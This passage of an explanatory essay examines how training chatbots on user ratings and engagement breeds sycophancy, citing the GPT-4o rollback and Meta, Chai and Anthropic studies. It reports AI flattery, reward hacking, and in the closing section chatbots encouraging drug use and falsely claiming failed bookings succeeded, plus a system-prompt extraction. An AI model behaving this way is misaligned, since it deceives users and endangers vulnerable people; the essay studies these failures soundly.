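# Why AI developers keep training chatbots on user ratings and engagement

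## What user ratings and engagement signals are, and how they shape a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Companies then train them further to act as conversational assistants, partly using data from the people who use the product. When a user clicks a thumb under an answer, picks one of two answers on the screen, or comes back the next day, the developer can use the record to adjust the model or to choose between versions of it. These records cost little to collect and come from the people the product is for, but using them can also make a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

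A user rating is an explicit judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a vote for one answer over another. An engagement signal measures behaviour, such as how many messages someone sends or how long they stay. Two common engagement signals are retention (the share of users who come back after a given period) and daily active users (the number of different people who use the product on a given day).

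Users rarely rate the messages they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, the assistant built into Meta's apps, put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. Users' behaviour, however, provides data at every turn. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), which covers Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a signal that records whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

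Ratings and engagement signals overlap. Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' first-day ratings with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The calculation adjusted for first-day usage, but the result is still a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both click hearts and return. Meta's researchers chose hearts as a training signal partly because of this link, so training a model on ratings may in effect train it on a proxy for retention.

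### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. For example, someone asked whether it had been all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins was deliberate and visitors should take their rubbish home. When researchers put the question to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the answer was that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The Decoder, a technology news site, retold the exchange from a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Part of the difficulty with sycophancy is that a reply like GPT-4o's contains little that is factually wrong.

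Researchers define sycophancy differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers only cases with a right answer. It measures how strongly, on average, a model's answers endorse a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues use a broader concept, social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook and self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement but flatters the person. Such exchanges have no answer key, so an accuracy test will not detect the sycophancy in them.

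In ordinary use, "sycophancy" implies insincerity for personal gain, a motive that Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, regard as distinctively human. Applied to a chatbot, the word describes a pattern in the answers without implying a motive. They also complain that researchers who measure this pattern have not studied how people perceive it, so published rates depend a good deal on the researchers' own definitions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites an older description from a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which sycophants do whatever makes you "short-term happy" regardless of the consequences. A thumbs-up usually records short-term satisfaction too, because people tend to click it before they have acted on the advice.

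### How a click becomes a reward

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes the steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. It says the signals it chooses and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

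People cannot read and score every answer in a training run. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. When the data are choices between two answers, the usual method gives each answer a number r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, those answers get higher scores, and nothing in the procedure separates that tendency from a preference for good answers.

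Clicks on single answers need a slightly different method because there is no second answer to compare. Han and colleagues collected a million exchanges from Meta AI and over-sampled those with heart reactions, which were rare, until they made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart.

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how the score then changes the chatbot in an idealised case. Reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is how hard the developer optimises, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Whether flattery becomes more common depends on whether flattering answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. The same holds for a simpler method, in which the developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the top score.

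### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model can give two answers to a request for advice, one candid and one flattering. The developer's primary reward, which stands for accuracy and helpfulness, is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. A second reward model predicts thumbs-up, and there the candid answer gets 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The developer puts weight w on thumbs-up and 1 − w on the primary reward. The totals are then

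candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

and the flattering answer comes out ahead once 0.7w exceeds 0.3, that is, once w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

The last column below shows the result of the multiplication rule, assuming the model initially gave the two answers equally often and β is 10.

| Weight on thumbs-up (w) | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering answers after training |
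|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% |

The flattering answer becomes more common even below the threshold. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still has the higher total reward, but the flattering one appears about six times as often as it would with no weight on thumbs-up. The threshold equals the candid answer's lead on the primary reward divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on thumbs-up, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4). If the candid answer leads by only 0.1 on the primary reward, the threshold falls to 0.2. This could plausibly happen with personal advice, which has no answer key.

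Meta has run something close to this experiment, and even a minority weight on predicted hearts noticeably changed the model. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Hearts thus made up none, about 9% or about 23% of the total weight, though these shares correspond only loosely to w because each reward had its own set of prompts. In a live trial, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the 0.1 weight and 28% with the 0.3 weight, while helpfulness scores in offline tests fell by 4% and 16%.

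### How approval decides which model users get

User approval affects a model through the reward used in training. It can also affect the developer's decision, after training, about whether a candidate model should replace the current one.

Developers usually use A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. OpenAI runs one on a small share of users after a candidate model passes its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta's tests for its chat characters typically give 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. Nie and colleagues define two measures for these tests: engagement breadth, the average share of periods in the week during which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the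 product. Of eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025, seven raised both measures.

Removing ratings from the reward does not change this step. In the same example, suppose a developer sets w to zero and trains two candidates on slightly different data. By chance, the first flatters users in 10% of its answers and the second in 20%. If users give thumbs-up at the same rates as before, they approve 54% of the first candidate's answers and 58% of the second's. The first candidate has higher average quality on the primary reward, at 0.77 against 0.74. A developer who chooses by user ratings still releases the second, even though its training used no ratings. If the next round of training starts from that model, the extra flattery carries over.

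A release test only chooses among a few candidate models, whereas reinforcement learning scores a huge number of individual answers, so each test can change a model only as much as the candidates differ. But developers also use these tests to choose training methods. Meta compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms this way and switched to the one whose model had 1.5% more engagement breadth, a choice that affects every later model.

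Meta's case is the clearest evidence that a developer can limit the first route while continuing to use the second. Nie and colleagues built models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, so a model trained on those clicks would drift towards sycophancy. The team still used the predictions to help rank candidate answers for its training set, a milder form of the first route, and continued to run an A/B test on engagement for each new model.

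Engagement can rise without more flattery. Adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7%, perhaps because people liked the pictures. The release test can also catch a fault in the reward. Meta's twelfth version scored extremely well on the reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live trial. However, the response metrics that the team lists include false refusals, preachy tone and emoji but not sycophancy, so a version that gained users by flattering them would have passed as an improvement.

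The same score can be used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the average predicted-heart score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual change in hearts, and Han and colleagues proposed using it to block releases that would do worse. They wanted to combine it with other checks because relying on it alone would overvalue a positive tone. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it no longer trains on hearts while still using them to decide which versions to release.

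### The commercial argument

One explanation for why developers keep these signals is financial. On this account, ratings are useful, so developers have an ongoing reason to collect them. Users reward flattery with clicks and perhaps with return visits, and returning users bring in revenue. If one company holds back alone, it loses users to its rivals. Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity are too weak to offset these incentives, so user approval continues to influence the reward, the release decision, or both.

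Cheng and colleagues found that participants in their experiments preferred sycophantic models and were more inclined to use them again. They infer that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy and that accountability has to come from outside. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead treats the effect of market forces as an open empirical question, including whether they will make sycophancy more common or more consequential.

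The first link may be the argument's weak point, because it could be enough to explain the practice by itself. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and even a developer with no investors or competitors would want to know that. The commercial explanation adds something only if revenue or competition pushes the weight on user approval above what usefulness alone would justify, or keeps it there after the harm has become plain. A company that cut the weight, lost users as a result and still kept the cut would be evidence against the argument.

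## How ChatGPT was trained on user approval, 2024 to 2025

Much of what the public knows about training a chatbot on user approval comes from one model, GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default in May 2024. OpenAI released an update to that model in April 2025, withdrew it the same month, and published two post-mortems on it. The main source for the year before the update is newspaper reporting, much of it from employees who spoke anonymously.

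### Training on side-by-side choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). People involved in the training told the Journal that ChatGPT offered these choices millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the results. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person said the method was to train a language model to have the same preferences as users in the comparisons, then put that model into the training algorithm and "max out the score". The model trained on users' preferences is a reward model that learns from pairs of answers, the usual method described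 in the previous section.

The paired answers differed only slightly, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a licensed copy of a later Journal article. When two answers give much the same information, tone has more influence on which one people pick, so the comparisons may have been especially sensitive to warmth and praise. Neither article includes data on what users were responding to.

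Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, people who worked on them told the Journal, but users liked them. Before the launch, OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two models' answers to the same prompt, and that version did far better than staff had expected. After the launch, GPT-4o topped the leaderboard with record scores. OpenAI also tracked the model's effect on daily active users, which employees could see on internal dashboards, and one person who worked on the model called the rise a "wow" bump.

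The LM Arena result adds little independent confirmation. Visitors there choose between two answers, much as some ChatGPT users do, so a model trained to be preferred in one setting should do well in the other. The rise in daily users is more informative because it reflects what people did with the product. But the only source for the size of the rise is one unnamed person, who gave no figure. GPT-4o could also handle images and audio, which may have attracted people by itself.

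The training could have been useful even if scores in science and reasoning stayed flat. Many people use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting emails, and science tests don't measure how well it does them. But if the employees are right, OpenAI kept the method because users preferred the results, not because it made the model much better at hard technical problems.

Engineers kept using the signals to train later updates. Some staff had already warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it. The Journal does not identify these staff or specify what harm they expected.

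OpenAI's own notes are evidence that user preference also affected which versions it released. In August 2024 the company announced an update to GPT-4o, giving as its reason that users "tend to prefer" the new version in experiments and qualitative feedback. It said the update was not a new frontier-class model. It also said it was still working out how to measure and describe such changes in behaviour, so it knew that people preferred the new version before it could say exactly what was different.

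By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had also become an important measure for OpenAI. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, described the change in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley said this was controversial because colleagues who were used to judging their work by impressive research demonstrations did not see why usage mattered.

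### The March 2025 version, GG

On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that staff called GG. OpenAI's notes listed better coding, closer attention to instructions, slightly shorter answers with fewer emojis, and "fuzzy" improvements such as a better grasp of what people meant by a request. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the first release notes amounted to a single tweet. Willison (2025) also noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that GG had just taken second place on LM Arena.

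The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted OpenAI to behaviour it had not seen before. The emails came before the April update, so it cannot have caused those conversations. Some of the emails may well concern versions even earlier than GG, which appeared only in the last days of March.

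### The added thumbs reward

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. For the April update, these included better use of user feedback, more recent data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI wrote in its second post-mortem, on 2 May, that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

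One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post does not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

Adjustments that pass separate tests might still fail together, as the illustrative example in the previous section can show. In that example, the candid answer scored higher than the flattering one as long as user approval made up less than about 43% of the total reward. Suppose a developer gives the primary reward a weight of 0.7 and tests two approval signals, side-by-side choices and thumbs, each with a weight of 0.3. With either signal alone, approval makes up 30% of the total, and the candid answer still scores higher. With both, approval makes up 0.6 out of 1.3, or 46%, and the flattering answer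 scores higher. Under the same training rule, the share of flattering answers rises from 29% with one signal to 56% with both. The weights are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signals favour flattery equally.

Whether anything like this happened at OpenAI depends on how it used each kind of data. In the May post-mortem, OpenAI described thumbs data as the new reward and said only that it looks at side-by-side preferences in A/B tests. The Journal's sources described side-by-side choices as a training signal for GPT-4o from before its launch. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices from the start and added a reward based on thumbs data in April 2025.

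OpenAI's two posts are hard to reconcile on the thumbs data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company generally teaches its models, and said the mistake in this update was to focus too much on short-term feedback. Within days, the second post described a thumbs reward that the update had introduced. OpenAI may have previously used the clicks in some other way, such as selecting training examples, or it may have added a new thumbs signal to an existing one, but neither post settles the question.

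Some OpenAI employees supported the general explanation under their own names. Will Depue, a member of the technical staff, attributed the flattery to training on short-term user feedback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated feedback. Her comment is quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a reconstruction of the episode by four former US government technologists.

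### Why OpenAI released HH

Engineers built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed on the record only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The claim about daily returns would be the most direct sign that engagement influenced the choice of model, but it depends on the four unnamed employees.

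OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before release, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

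OpenAI's account of the warning is milder. It wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but said that testers had not explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. It is unclear from the accounts whether the people who approved HH were specifically warned about flattery or received only a vague complaint. The Slack messages, if they still exist, could probably settle this.

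OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could back up the testers' impressions. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which does not include excessive praise of ordinary users. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test, since its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

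Georgetown Law also notes that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left over the previous year and that the company had reportedly cut the time it spent on safety testing. Both may have contributed, but more time for the same tests would not have exposed a behaviour that none of them measured.

OpenAI had good test scores and a successful user trial, but some expert testers had doubts. The company wrote that it launched the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and that this was the wrong call. This is the best-supported fact in the case because OpenAI itself admitted that user approval had outweighed its testers' concerns. Who made the decision is not public.

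A team that regarded users as the best judges of a chatbot would have made the same choice, so the admission does not show that money was the reason. The employees' account of daily returns fits a commercial motive better, but OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

### The rollback to GG

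OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", and OpenAI promised in the release notes that the model would be better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

Complaints started immediately. One user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. Some replies were more dangerous. In one case cited by Georgetown Law, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

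Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Staff met in a makeshift war room that day to examine what had gone into HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff concluded the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This could mean thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices or both.

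HH did well in an A/B test but caused an outcry within days, possibly because the test measured averages, while the complaints came from what the Times called OpenAI's "most vocal users". Some of them began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. A small share of very bad conversations can cause a scandal while barely changing an average. OpenAI has not reported that ratings or return visits fell after the release, so the rollback is not evidence that typical users had come to dislike HH.

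If the four employees are right about users returning daily, OpenAI gave up a version that increased engagement. This is some evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that a company keeps whatever increases use. But HH had become a public embarrassment, and keeping it might have done the company more harm than good.

OpenAI restored a version called GG. The company described its responses as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Better coding also has commercial value, but wanting to keep it is a different motive from wanting users to come back for the praise.

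None of these accounts measures how sycophantic GG was compared with HH or earlier versions. The Journal reported that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and assigned more resources to the problem, so the company evidently did not consider it solved.

### Which change caused the flattery

OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, but GG, the March version, was already sycophantic, so the reward is unlikely to be the whole cause. The side-by-side choices may also have contributed, because the Journal's sources say OpenAI had been training on such data since before GPT-4o's launch. This evidence is circumstantial, as no account lists what went into GG.

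The system prompt may have contributed to HH's behaviour. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing it. According to the text he posted, quoted in Fortune (2025), the prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", and OpenAI changed the prompt after the rollback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI said that it changed the prompt on Sunday night to mitigate much of the damage quickly. Even if that worked, it would not prove that the old prompt caused the behaviour, since an instruction can suppress a habit that the model learned in training. OpenAI later replaced the whole model, which suggests that it did not consider a new prompt sufficient.

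Memory is another candidate. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The Decoder reported a different explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said ChatGPT's developers trained it to flatter because users were extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. If he is right, the flattery was a partly deliberate response to users' hurt feelings and did not depend on a mistake in weighting the April rewards. This is one person's account from outside OpenAI, but it could help explain why the problem existed before HH.

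OpenAI could separate these causes by retraining the April model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. The staff who examined what went into HH may have done something similar. Publicly, though, the company offered only an "early assessment" that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

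OpenAI kept training on user feedback. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from gaining too much influence. When Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google in December 2025, he called in a memo to staff for "better use of user signals".

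## What ratings measure and what training on them rewards

Developers have engineering reasons to keep training on user feedback, even after an episode like the GPT-4o update. The main alternative is to pay annotators to compare answers using written guidelines, which is slow and expensive, and the annotators mostly judge answers to other people's requests. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Someone who wants help with a message to their sister probably knows better than a contractor whether the draft sounds right.

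### The technical case for ratings

Users produce far more data than paid annotators can, and more data improves the results. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai's researchers trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million chatbot replies, each labelled by whether the user wrote back, then used the models to choose replies in the live app. Every tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, whereas making the reward model ten times larger added about 5.

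Projects that pay people for rankings typically collect tens of thousands of them. Chai's fitted line implies that a reward model trained on 62,000 examples would make conversations about 4% longer than with no reward model. With 24 million examples the gain was 50%, although about 14 percentage points of that came from showing the reward model more of each conversation. These figures show that more data helps a developer predict and influence what users do, but not that the replies got better in any other sense.

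A reward model can learn from feedback on single answers, such as clicks, almost as well as from paired comparisons. To test this, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answers as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A developer can therefore use clicks it already has, at almost no extra cost.

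Live use can also expose faults that offline tests miss, though the published evidence for this is thin. For example, tests that score only the text of a reply don't measure how long it took to arrive. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with a two-second delay they became 6% shorter. As described earlier, Meta's chat-character team found in a live trial that a version with excellent offline scores reduced use. Both examples, however, rely on engagement signals rather than ratings. Han and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on hearts can predict how many hearts a new chatbot will get, but this does not show that hearts can reveal a fault nobody had thought to test for.

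### Who clicks, and what a click leaves out

Users give a heart to one in a thousand Meta AI messages. Hearts are more common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where the user is bonding with the AI, and people often use them to end a chat on a friendly note. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns a good deal about companionship and goodbyes, but presumably much less about practical tasks such as spreadsheet work.

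Chai dealt with the rarity of ratings by asking users to rate 5% of replies. Of the ratings it received, 84% were the maximum four stars and fewer than 2% were one star, so a four-star rating carried little information. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by about 1%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by about 10%. The ratings seem to have been useful mainly for avoiding bad replies, and even then training on them lengthened conversations much less than training on labels based on whether users kept writing.

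Rare clicks also make experiments noisy. Meta's trial of hearts as a reward gave each version of the chatbot at least a million prompts, or only about a thousand hearts at the usual rate. The reported 9.7% rise for the moderate version has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. The 28% rise for the more heavily trained version is much more certain, with an interval of about 19% to 37%.

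A thumbs-up at the end of a long exchange may refer to the last answer, an earlier one or the whole conversation. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one, so Meta's reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on a separate safety reward instead. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model ranked the one with the heart higher 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Some users had put hearts on answers they believed were correct, and those hearts were only as reliable as the users' knowledge.

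Developers could try to measure, weeks later, whether advice helped someone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for optimising chatbots for long-term well-being, call this a credit-assignment problem because the outcomes are delayed and hard to observe, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. Meta and Chai had a similar problem with retention. Han and colleagues found long-term signals much harder to predict from a model's answers, and Irvine and colleagues point out that measuring thirty-day retention takes thirty days and requires keeping the same users on the same chatbot. A developer with no wish to flatter users could therefore keep using quick clicks just because they are convenient.

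### Chai's reward for engagement, 2023

Chai's system is old by the field's standards, but it shows unusually clearly that the choice of signal matters. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, that the company had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send. Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself with these rewards, so the gains came entirely from selecting among the replies.

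The company compared reward models that predicted different things, testing each on a separate group of new users for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users asked to regenerate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
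| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people typing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The gain was twice as large when Chai chose replies that people accepted without asking for another, though conversation length barely changed. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real. It suggests that users' satisfaction with a reply predicted their return better than whether they stayed in the conversation, which is a reason to listen to users' judgements.

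According to the paper's abstract, a 70% increase in conversation length translates into the 30% rise in retention, but in the results, the version with the 30% rise had conversations only 17% longer. Several other figures appear only as an X. More importantly, Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy, safety or flattery. A reply can hold someone's attention by being funny or by agreeing with everything they say, and the experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

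### Meta's reward for hearts, 2025

Han and colleagues did change the chatbot's training, using the three weights on hearts described earlier. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and repeatedly trained it on the best of four sampled answers.

Besides being less helpful, the heart-trained versions gave unsafe answers to about 13% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with about 11% for the baseline. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation where people had already been giving them.

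It also produced a clear case of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because users tended to give hearts when they were leaving. The chatbot learned this association and used the word more often, in 2.0% of its messages in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, up from 0.7% in the baseline. In some conversations with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot wished them a fantastic day, then did so again after each further message.

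Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Such questions are an ordinary way of prolonging a chat, so a company trying to maximise time in the app would probably not want fewer of them. The same researchers found that hearts correlate with retention across users, but ratings and engagement signals can still push a model in different directions, even when the company values both.

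The team didn't test whether the chatbot became more sycophantic. Its more positive tone makes that plausible, but a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. One reply that the reward model scored highly used affectionate slang to encourage a user to change course, saying that the "thug life" was not their whole story and that they could choose a different path. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should stop pointless goodbyes. This would be less effective against flattery if the people who supply the helpfulness judgements also like flattery.

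### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. Crowdworkers had marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The model predicted 71% of the choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

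Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for its Claude 2 chatbot on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher almost half the time. The researchers had made the test deliberately hard by selecting the false answers from thousands of attempts for their high scores. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges did not hold the false beliefs themselves,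 so wanting to hear that they were right cannot explain their mistakes. Some of the bias towards sycophantic answers may come from difficulty in recognising that a persuasive argument supports something false.

The effect on the chatbot was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user said they liked it, and it repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem more often. But when the researchers used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

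Shapira and colleagues derive how much a biased reward can add to what is already there. For a user with a false belief, let p be the share of answers that endorse the belief before optimisation. The change in that share is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) among endorsing and correcting answers, and Z is the average among all answers. Suppose m₁ is 2.7 times m₀. A model that endorses the belief 1% of the time rises to 2.7%, one at 50% rises to 73%, and one at 90% rises to 96%. The same bias in the reward thus does little to a model that almost never flatters, and its effect also looks small in a model that nearly always does. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common. The theory supports the idea that preference training can amplify sycophancy, but it also makes the model's state before that training important.

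None of this evidence isolates the effect of thumbs-up clicks in a live product. Crowdworkers are paid to think about which answer is more helpful, while users may be more inclined to reward agreement because the belief at stake is their own.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated user ratings to find out what happens when user feedback is the training target. The main experiments started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the positive and negative examples, then ran another round.

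Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One group of simulated users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Another group asked it to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the bookings had succeeded. Even conscientious raters can't prevent this, because they can't mark down a lie they have no way to notice.

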